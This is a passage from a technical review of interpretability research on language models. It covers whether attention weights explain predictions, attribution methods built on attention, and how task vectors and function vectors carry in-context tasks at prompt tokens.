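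In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the network rated a film review as strongly negative, with an output of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its attention fell largely on the word "waste", which is a plausible explanation for the rating, but they found that a very different set of weights, emphasizing "was", also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of just 0.006.

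Jain and Wallace compared attention's ranking of words with rankings from other measures, using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. One of these measures was the gradient, which indicates how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. The average *τ* between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on baseball and hockey. When they replaced the recurrent component with one that processes each word separately, the average rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the recurrent component had lowered the agreement, because its state for one word can contain information about all the others.

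They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the mathematical maximum. The main exception was a positive diagnosis of diabetes, where a few words in the notes are decisive and moving attention away from them did change the output. In the other cases, the weights may have mattered so little because attention averages the words' states. If the state of every word in a film review already contains the verdict, any weights that add up to 1 produce nearly the same average. The test may therefore be detecting that the information is spread over many positions, which a heat map does not show.

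Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention ranks the states that enter the attention step by their importance. This is a weaker requirement than explaining the whole prediction from the words onward. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 again, and checked how the output changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

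Serrano and Smith found that removing the state with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in their main type of network, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of test cases, even though this network typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. They then removed states one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. Removing states in order of gradient instead often took fewer removals. This was true for more than half of the texts in 10 of 16 networks that mix information between words before the attention step. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, better than chance but far from reliable.

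Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had generated new weights separately for each text, by shuffling or by an automated search, and had bypassed the part of the network that normally computes them. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights lead to the same result. Finding such combinations for individual texts does not show that a trained network could produce them consistently. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

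In their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that giving all words equal weight barely harmed the classification of news articles (F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.964 to 0.960). These networks did not need attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news data from the comparison. For the remaining tasks, they trained adversarial networks to imitate an ordinary network's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. The adversarial networks managed this, though their attention could not differ as much from the original as in the text-by-text search.

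Finally, they checked whether the adversarial weights were as informative as the ordinary ones. They imposed each set on a simple network that sees every word in isolation, trained it, and measured its F1 score:

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
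| From the ordinary network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped in every task. The adversarial weights were usually much worse, and for both kinds of review they were worse than equal weights. Attention had evidently picked out words that matter for the task, but this does not show that the ordinary network's own prediction depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial networks should worry anyone who uses attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They think heat maps are easier to defend as plausible explanations, which make sense to people but may not reflect what happened inside the network.

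### Weighting by the length of the vector

Kobayashi and colleagues studied the part of the formula that heat maps omit. They used BERT, a transformer with 144 heads that fills in missing words, and ran it on 992 Wikipedia passages. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. But changing the separator's weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, and Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when there is no information for them to collect.

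Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the weighted vector, ‖*α*(*t*, *j*) *f*(*j*)‖, rather than the weight alone, and found that separators and punctuation contributed little. For separators, the weight and the length of *f*(*j*) tended to offset each other, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The length of *f*(*j*) correlated at 0.75 with a word's rarity, while the weight had almost no correlation with it (0.06).

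For most tokens the correction is modest, because the length of *f*(*j*) is typically within about 22% of its average. But in the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, enough to reverse an eightfold difference in weight like the one in the corn example. The corrected measure still leaves out the vector's direction and any cancellation between heads. In the table for the corn prompt, it would rank "Green" first, although "Green" contributes nothing to the answer.

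### Averaged attention in text generators

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers, which have only one attention mechanism. In a transformer that generates text, information passes through many layers of heads, and the residual stream preserves the information already at each position. The early results, whether for or against attention as an explanation, therefore do not necessarily apply to these transformers.

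Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested text generators directly. They started from the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) might act as relays that pass context along a sentence. If they do, more attention to them might help the model use earlier text. The experimenters added a constant *δ* to the attention score of every function token before the scores became weights:

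*α*′(*t*, *j*) = exp(score(*t*, *j*) + *B*(*j*)) / Σᵢ exp(score(*t*, *i*) + *B*(*i*))

where *B*(*j*) is *δ* for function tokens and 0 for all others. Their largest *δ* was 2. At a distance of 5 tokens, it raised the average attention to function tokens from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are increases of 16% and 24%.

The extra attention had little benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B's performance improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances but fell by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B's performance fell by up to 5.03 points.

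The experiment has clear limits, most of which Dangal and Shakya acknowledge:

- All the models were base models, without training to follow instructions, and had at most 3.2 billion parameters.
- The same constant went into every head of every layer. If a few heads do use function tokens as relays, the change may have helped those heads and disturbed the rest.
- For the two LLaMA models, the results come from only two runs with different random samples.
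- The experimenters confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens and for the largest constant. At 40 to 90 tokens, where they report no benefit, a sink may have absorbed the change. The largest drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B occurred with a *δ* of 0.1, a twentieth of the value they had checked.

A second test compared how quickly each model's average attention falls with distance and how well the model retrieves a fact. The text contained four similar sentences, each with an invented name, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

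| Model | Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Success at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the fall in attention does not predict retrieval. Their numbers don't support this well, since the model whose attention falls least is also the best at retrieval and the one whose attention falls most is the worst. With three models that differ in many other ways, the agreement could easily be a coincidence, but it is no evidence against a link. The results within each model are more telling. OPT-1.3B succeeded in 36% of trials at 10 tokens and in 84% at 80, even though its average attention was much lower at the longer distance. (The spacing between the four facts also changed with distance, so this comparison isn't clean either.)

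Sinks also distort averages. In the same study, average attention fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens of distance and then levelled off, but in LLaMA-3.2-1B it jumped at exactly 100 tokens to 3.7 times its level at 5 tokens. The sampling had made that distance coincide with the beginning of the text, so the average included the sink. Dangal and Shakya excluded the point.

Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did. At 80 tokens, the target's probability fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. This result also fits the formula for a head's output. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model new hidden states in which to gather context, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only copies more of what its state already contains. However, the random words went into random places, so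 part of the difference may come from the position rather than the comma.

Together, these experiments are a good reason to distrust attention averaged over all heads, but they provide little evidence about individual heads whose roles researchers have established by patching, such as Name Movers.

### Attribution learned from attention

When some heads are informative and others are not, averaging their attention weights can obscure what the informative heads show. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. The model answered correctly and mentioned all three of the player's distances, which were 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended to exactly these numbers in the report. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25,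 attended to seemingly unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest for a token with no obvious connection to the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of the prompt as

score(piece) = Σ *θ*(ℓ, *h*) × attention(ℓ, *h*, piece), over all layers ℓ and heads *h*

where attention(ℓ, *h*, piece) is the total weight that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients *θ* come from experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers blocked attention to random halves of the prompt's pieces, 32 times over, and recorded how the probability of the response changed. They then chose the coefficients so that the scores predicted these changes as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new response takes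 less than half the time of a single run.

AT2 predicted the effects of removing text better than gradients or averaged attention did for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It performed about as well as methods that remove text dozens of times for every new response. The gap was wide for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task at hand, so the useful heads seem to be much the same across these tasks. Deleting passages with low AT2 scores also improved the models' answers to questions that require combining two passages out of several.

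Attention weights can be good evidence of which parts of a prompt influence a response, if interventions have first shown which heads to rely on. AT2 identifies the influential text but not the hidden states that carry the influence. A word may matter because a head attends to it directly or because an intermediate token passed on its content. AT2's scores also cover whole sentences of a response, so they do not isolate what the model uses at the last prompt token to produce the first output token.

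Another approach combines weights with gradients. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and set negative gradients to zero. A large weight then counts only if increasing it would raise the prediction's score. Since a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, the product may be a poor estimate of a large change's effect, such as that of removing the weight.

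### Why a head attends where it does

All of these methods take the weights as given. Researchers at Anthropic have also tried to explain the weights themselves. A score is the match between a query from one hidden state and a key from another. If each state is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over all pairs of parts:

score(*t*, *j*) = Σₐ Σ_b match(part *a* of *h*(*t*), part *b* of *h*(*j*))

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, obtain the parts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few features, many with a recognisable meaning. Sorting the pairs by size then shows which combination of features made a head attend to a position.

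Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" when asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). Tracing the answer back through the attention heads showed that it came from the "B" in the prompt, but not why the heads had selected "B" rather than "A" or "C". The pairs of features explained the choice. A "correct answer" feature at the tokens of the right option matched a feature at the last position that is active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. In this prompt, then, the model had already marked the right option as correct at that option's own tokens, and only had to find it from the last position.

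Kamath and colleagues also asked a model whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. They found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. The first set was active for "yellow", where the model answered "Yes", and the second for "red", where it answered "No". An average over all heads might look much the same in both cases, because the attention goes to the same word. To test their account, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads only. Attention shifted from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

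When the interventions changed some heads, others apparently compensated. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". To prevent this prediction, Kamath and colleagues had to remove the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of 3 to 10% of the heads. When they kept the attention weights of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

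The method breaks down the score of one position at a time, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the competing positions. Because the autoencoders do not capture everything in a hidden state, Kamath and colleagues could not find out how the model had arrived at the "correct answer" feature. They demonstrated the method on only a few short prompts in one model.

A head may also do more than its role on one prompt shows. Luger and colleagues examined the head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions and found no such questions among the texts that activated it most strongly. It seems to pick out relevant content more generally, for instance in dialogues. Another head, known from earlier work for measuring the length of a line of text, also has two unrelated roles, linking the pieces of long words and linking the two tokens that make up a year. When the researchers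 varied the year in a sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the heat maps nor the pairs of features had revealed.

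## Does the last prompt token hold a task learned from examples?

In 2023, two research groups independently found ways to test whether the last arrow in a prompt like the corn example holds the task or only the answer. Most later work on the question builds on their experiments.

### Separating the task from the query

Hendel and colleagues call the examples *S* and the word to be completed, here "Corn", the query *x*. Their hypothesis is that the model's output *T* for the whole prompt splits into two steps:

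*T*([*S*, *x*]) = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* = *A*(*S*)

In the first *L* layers, the learning step *A* compresses the examples into a single vector *θ* at the last arrow. In the remaining layers, the application step *f* uses *θ* and the query without accessing the examples directly.

An ordinary run cannot test this, because the steps can overlap. In the first *L* layers the last arrow can attend to "Corn", so its state might already contain the answer. In the later layers it can attend to the examples, so it might not need *θ*. The experimenters therefore used two runs:

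1. The model processes "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query. The software saves the last arrow's state after layer *L*, which is the task vector *θ*.
2. The model processes only "Corn →". After layer *L*, the software overwrites the arrow's state with *θ*, and the remaining layers run as usual.

If the saved state held a finished answer, that answer would be the colour of a plum. The second run contains no examples, so only the inserted state can supply the task. Overwriting the arrow's state also deletes any information it held about "Corn", so the later layers must get the query from the position of "Corn" itself.

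Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word, forming a gerund or naming a country's capital. They used seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose *L* on separate data, and the best choice was a middle layer in every model. With the task vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10 to 20%.

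Results for individual tasks differ widely from these averages. LLaMA 13B put verbs into the past tense with an accuracy of 1.00 using the vector, 0.98 using examples and 0.01 using neither. Pythia 2.8B translated English into Spanish with an accuracy of only 0.26 using the vector, compared with 0.76 using examples. When the task was to pick the first letter of a list, LLaMA 7B already scored 0.87 using neither, so the vector could add little.

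In LLaMA 7B, vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, even when the examples and the dummy query changed. Applying the unembedding to a vector sometimes produced words that describe the task. In LLaMA 13B, the French-to-English vector gave "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. The corresponding vector in Pythia 12B gave mostly single letters and common short words, but it worked at least as well. Its accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.80 when the model was given examples. For LLaMA 13B, the figures were 0.54 and 0.72.

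### The conflict test

The two-run procedure shows that the last arrow's state is sufficient for the task when there are no examples to consult. In an ordinary prompt the examples are still there, and the later layers might use them. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model examples of one task and inserted the task vector of another:

| Task in the examples | Task in the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
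|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | Gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model usually performed the inserted task rather than the one in the examples. After the last arrow's state was overwritten, the later layers mostly did not recover the original task from the examples, although they could still attend to them. This is stronger evidence than the test without examples, but it covers only three pairs of tasks. The published figures also don't show in how many of the remaining errors the model performed the examples' task. And the test concerns only the layers after *L*. Before that point, the model needs the examples, and information about the task may also collect at earlier tokens.

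### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over 100 prompts with ten examples each. Then they shuffled the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average, *ā*. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

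CIE(head) = *P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head output = *ā*) − *P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "small" as the opposite of "big" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's CIE on that prompt is 0.15. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives one score per head.

GPT-J has 448 heads. The researchers kept the ten with the highest scores, because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. These ten heads sit mainly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which in the corn prompt would be "Red" and "Green". The function vector *v* for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

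*v*(task) = Σ *ā*(head, task), over the selected heads

Instead of overwriting the last token's state, the experimenters added this vector to it, usually about a third of the way up the model. For comparison, they also tried adding the average of the last token's whole state:

| Model and prompt | Nothing added | Average state added | Function vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
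| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | not reported | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | not reported | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks and count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J therefore means that, with the vector, the model answered a little over half of these queries correctly. On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

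Function vectors also worked in running text. After a sentence opening such as "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the word's opposite within five tokens 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% of the time without it. The researchers added the vector again at every new token, so the result doesn't show that adding it once is enough for a longer answer.

Making a certain class of words more likely, such as the names of capitals, accounts for only part of a function vector's effect. Todd and colleagues tested this by building substitute vectors that, when passed through the unembedding, gave almost the same probabilities as the original for its 100 top words. The antonym substitute reached 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real vector. Matching the whole vocabulary raised this to 39.6%, but the equivalent substitute for capitals reached only 29.0%, against 83.2% for the real vector.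 *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared 72 combinations of task and model and found ten in which a function vector induced the task even though applying the unembedding to the intermediate states did not reveal it. The researchers had expected the reverse, readable states that could not steer the model.

Some function vectors can be combined. Starting with the vector for "give the capital of the first country", subtracting the one for "copy the first item" and adding the one for "copy the last item" should produce a vector for "give the capital of the last country". GPT-J scored 60% on that task with the combined vector and 32% with ten examples. But the method doesn't always work. For translating the last word into French, the combined vector scored 6%, compared with 45% with examples.

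### The weak average and the collapse in late layers

The 9.5% for the average state is much lower than what Hendel and colleagues achieved with whole states from the same position, including in GPT-J, but the methods differ. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the existing state at a layer they had selected for the purpose, while Todd and colleagues added an average to the existing state. That average contains everything the prompts have in common, such as their format, as well as the task. It raised accuracy to 79.5% when added to a prompt with shuffled examples, which has the same format. The low figure therefore suggests that the task makes up only part of the last token's state, and that a few heads' outputs isolate this part better than the whole state does. The result also depends on the layer, since the average state produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time when added at layer 12.

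When Todd and colleagues added function vectors in the late layers, the effect fell almost to zero, most abruptly in the largest models. If a vector directly raised the scores of the right words, it should still work when added close to the read-out. The drop implies that later layers have to process the vector before it can affect the answer. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers the computation that performs the task and does not itself contain the result.

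They support this with an argument about antonyms. If adding a fixed vector *v* to the representation of a word produced its opposite, then

big + *v* = small and small + *v* = big

If adding a fixed vector *v* turned every word into its antonym, adding it twice would return the original word. Then 2*v* = 0, so *v* could not change any word. Yet adding a single antonym vector to the last token's state makes the model reverse words in both directions. The model must therefore do more than shift each word by a fixed amount.

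### Vectors trained instead of extracted

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, questioned whether late layers are really unable to use a task vector. They did not take the vector from a run with examples but trained it, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Starting from some vector *θ* added to a hidden state, they adjusted it step by step to minimise

−log *P*(correct answer | query, *θ*)

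The comparison in Llama-3.1-8B covered seven tasks, including antonyms, capitals and judging the sentiment of film reviews. At layer 16 of 32, the trained vectors reached 83.5%, slightly more than prompting with eight examples. Task vectors like those of Hendel and colleagues reached 37.8%, and function vectors 37.3%. The trained vectors were ahead at every layer and still had some effect in the late ones. The model can therefore still respond to a vector inserted that late, and the collapse that Todd and colleagues saw is specific to extracted vectors.

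Trained vectors work differently at different depths. When Yang, Cho and colleagues applied the unembedding to them, vectors trained for early layers yielded unrelated tokens, while those for late layers yielded tokens related to the task. The late vectors therefore push the output directly towards the possible answers. Early vectors end up pointing in similar directions because later layers rotate them, and a single linear map reproduced this effect for most layers. This weakens one step in the argument of Todd and colleagues, who took the late collapse as a sign of nonlinear computation. The collapse does show that later layers must transform the vector, but a linear transformation could be enough. Yang, Cho and colleagues tested the linear map on the sentiment task, which has only two possible answers, so the result may not carry over to antonyms, where every query needs a different word.

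The trained vectors also depended much less on the last token. When trained for the fourth token of the prompt, they still reached 78.4%, while both kinds of extracted vector scored under 3% there. This shows that the model can use a task vector at the fourth token, but not that it normally keeps the task there. Training uses the correct answers to find a vector that produces them, whether or not the model would compute that vector from examples. An extracted vector is therefore better evidence of where the task sits, even if it performs worse.

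Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, took a middle course. They built the vector from the model's own head outputs but learned how much weight to give each head:

*v*(ℓ) = Σⱼ *ω*(ℓ, *j*) *ā*(ℓ, *j*)

Here *ω*(ℓ, *j*) is the learned weight of head *j* in layer ℓ, and each layer receives its own vector. GPT-J has 448 of these weights to train. The method worked on language tasks and on small transformers that infer a numerical function from examples, where function vectors had failed.

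More recent methods are mainly designed to replace examples using little compute, and they have moved away from the single state at the last token. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) trains one vector for the last token and the words that introduce the answer, and another for most of the remaining prompt. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) intervenes on the output of the attention component and models the changes that examples cause there.

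### How examples might combine into a task vector

Neither of the 2023 papers explained how a task vector forms. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that it acts like a single example, blended from the ones in the prompt. If the examples are pairs of vectors *xᵢ* and *yᵢ*, and the model gives each pair a weight *βᵢ*, the blend is

*x̄* = Σ *βᵢ* *xᵢ* and *ȳ* = Σ *βᵢ* *yᵢ*

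They derived this for simplified transformers with linear attention that learn to predict *y* from *x*. When the blend is the only example available, such a model estimates the rule as the matrix *W* = *ȳ* *x̄*ᵀ and outputs *Wx* for a query *x*. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of *ȳ*.

The conjecture predicts that a single task vector will fail when a task runs in both directions, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The rank-one matrix *W* would have to satisfy *Wx* = *y* and *Wy* = *x*. Both outputs are multiples of *ȳ*, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Then *Wy* = *cWx* = *c*²*x*, which equals *x* only if *c* is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix therefore cannot swap two unrelated vectors, though it can copy its input or reverse its sign.

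Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. Each cell gives the accuracy with examples, then with the task vector:

| Pair | Forwards | Backwards | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Present tense and gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
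| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |

The letter-case task gives the clearest result because the model solved the mixed task perfectly with examples. With the task vector, it produced the right letter but could not select the right case. In the mixed translation task, the model succeeded only about half the time even with examples, so the vector's failure there is less informative. The vector still worked for copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues identify with the two values of *c* that the theory allows.

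These results fit the conjecture, but they don't rule out other explanations. For example, the model may use the query to determine which direction applies and store only that direction at the last token. A vector extracted with a lower-case dummy query would then encode "change to upper case" and fail on about half of the test queries, whatever the rank of any matrix. The theory also covers antonyms only if the model represents them by vectors of opposite sign, and the accuracies don't show that it does.

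In Llama-13B, a single task vector without examples averaged 72.3% accuracy over all groups of tasks, about as much as two real examples (72.9%). If the vector acts like one example, it is more informative than most. Overwriting every arrow in a four-example prompt with its own task vector raised average accuracy from 81.5% to 85.6%, slightly more than overwriting only the last arrow (84.7%).

Experiments on small models suggest that in-context learning does not always produce a task vector at the arrow. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers from scratch to infer a linear function from pairs of inputs and outputs. When the prompts began with a placeholder token and had nothing between input and output, a state extracted from the examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The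 models still did better with the examples themselves. When the prompts had an arrow-like token between input and output, the researchers found no sign of a task vector, although Dong and colleagues found one at such tokens in their linear-attention models.

Yang, Lin and colleagues suspect that large language models summarise the task at the arrow because they have learned from ordinary text what an arrow means. In a small model trained only on numbers, the arrow has no such meaning and is just an extra position. Task vectors also became less distinct in deeper models, where the information apparently spread over several layers. The researchers could make a model form a strong task vector at a chosen position by adding a term to the training objective that rewards doing so.

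Most function-vector studies average over many prompts, which hides how the examples in one prompt combine. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) therefore sums the selected heads' outputs for a single prompt and tests whether this sum can make the model perform the task in a prompt with uninformative examples.

### Differences between models

The original experiments covered a few model families, most of them now old. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and 11 tasks. They counted how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share of the accuracy that the model has with five examples:

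| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These are best-case numbers because the researchers tried every layer and kept the best. For the middle row, they also searched over the number of heads and the strength of the vector. Task vectors often performed well at one layer but poorly on average across all layers, so a study of only a few layers could easily miss them. They worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more.

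A handful of heads was not always enough to carry the task. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translating from English into another language generally took more heads than translating into English. Training a model to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared many features of the models' architectures and found no pattern that explained the differences.

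A failed insertion doesn't prove that the last token lacks the task, since the vector may have been too weak or may have missed some relevant heads. But given these results, nobody can assume that an untested model has a compact, transferable task vector.

### Differences between prompt formats

The last prompt token seems to hold more than the task, because the vector for "give the opposite" differs between a list of word pairs and a multiple-choice test. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites, synonyms and causes, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple choice in English. It used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and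 the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

They also looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie in much the same layers as the heads behind function vectors, but the top ten of each kind had no heads in common in three of the four models, and only one in the fourth.

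To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues gave the model ambiguous prompts with three examples of antonyms followed by two of translation into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally began the French word "salé" with a probability of 49% and gave "sweet" only 2%. Adding an antonym vector changed the output in ways that depended on the vector's origin:

| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
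|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions involving French | the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with the opening bracket, so the function vector evidently carried the form of the answer as well as the relation. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors still work when the template changes, with an average accuracy of 40.0% over 20 templates without examples, but their templates varied only the words and separators around the same kind of word pair.

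The angle between two vectors does not reliably predict whether they will transfer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes an earlier study of three tasks in which more similar vectors seemed to transfer worse, with a correlation of −0.572, but the relationship disappeared within each task. Opiełka and colleagues also found that patching head outputs from one format into another still identified the function-vector heads as the ones with a causal effect, while the heads that respond to the relation regardless of format had none. Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples, as they could strengthen a task the prompt already suggested but could not start one. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the heads that respond regardless of format detect the relation for the function-vector heads to use, or form a separate backup route.

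## What do the earlier tokens of the prompt hold?

The last arrow gets its information from earlier positions, and any of their hidden states might also hold the task. Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran probes and patches on the same prompts and compared the results at those positions.

### Decodable almost everywhere, transferable at the colon

Li and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Each example gave a query after "Q:" and, on a new line, its answer after "A:". The prompt ended with a new query and "A:", so its last token was a colon. The examples all had the same five format tokens: "Q", a colon, the line break, "A" and another colon. Any difference between tasks in the states at these tokens must come from the words around them.

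The 14 basic tasks included giving opposites, naming capitals and picking the middle word of five. For each layer and token, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell the tasks apart. For the patching test, they replaced the state at a format token in a prompt with only a query with the state at the same token in a prompt with examples. They searched for the best layer separately for each kind of token.

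Once the model had processed one complete example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly from nearly every format token. Accuracy stayed high on nine tasks that all used the same kind of word list, which suggests the probes were not just detecting vocabulary, such as the country names in a prompt about capitals. In the patching experiments, however, the state at the colon before an answer restored most tasks, while states from the other four tokens restored almost none. The few exceptions included picking the first of five words, and Li and colleagues suspect that these partly reflect answers that begin with the same token as the query. The transferable state thus appears at the colon before an answer, is absent from the format tokens that follow, and returns at the next such colon.

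### More examples, and two counting tasks

The hidden state at the colon before an answer combines information from several examples. Li and colleagues extracted this state as a vector after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples and inserted it into prompts with no examples. In 12 of the 14 tasks, the model was more accurate with vectors extracted after more examples, and this accuracy stayed at a fairly constant share of what the model achieved with the examples themselves. As examples were added, vectors for the same task also tended to become more alike in Gemma 3, though they became more varied in some Qwen3 models.

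The other two tasks were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. For example, counting the colours in "snake, gold, indigo" should give "two". The models became much better at counting with more examples, but the vector did not, and even after 32 examples it recovered less than half of the accuracy in all three Gemma models. The counting tasks also failed to transfer in Qwen3, as did translation into French and picking the first of five words.

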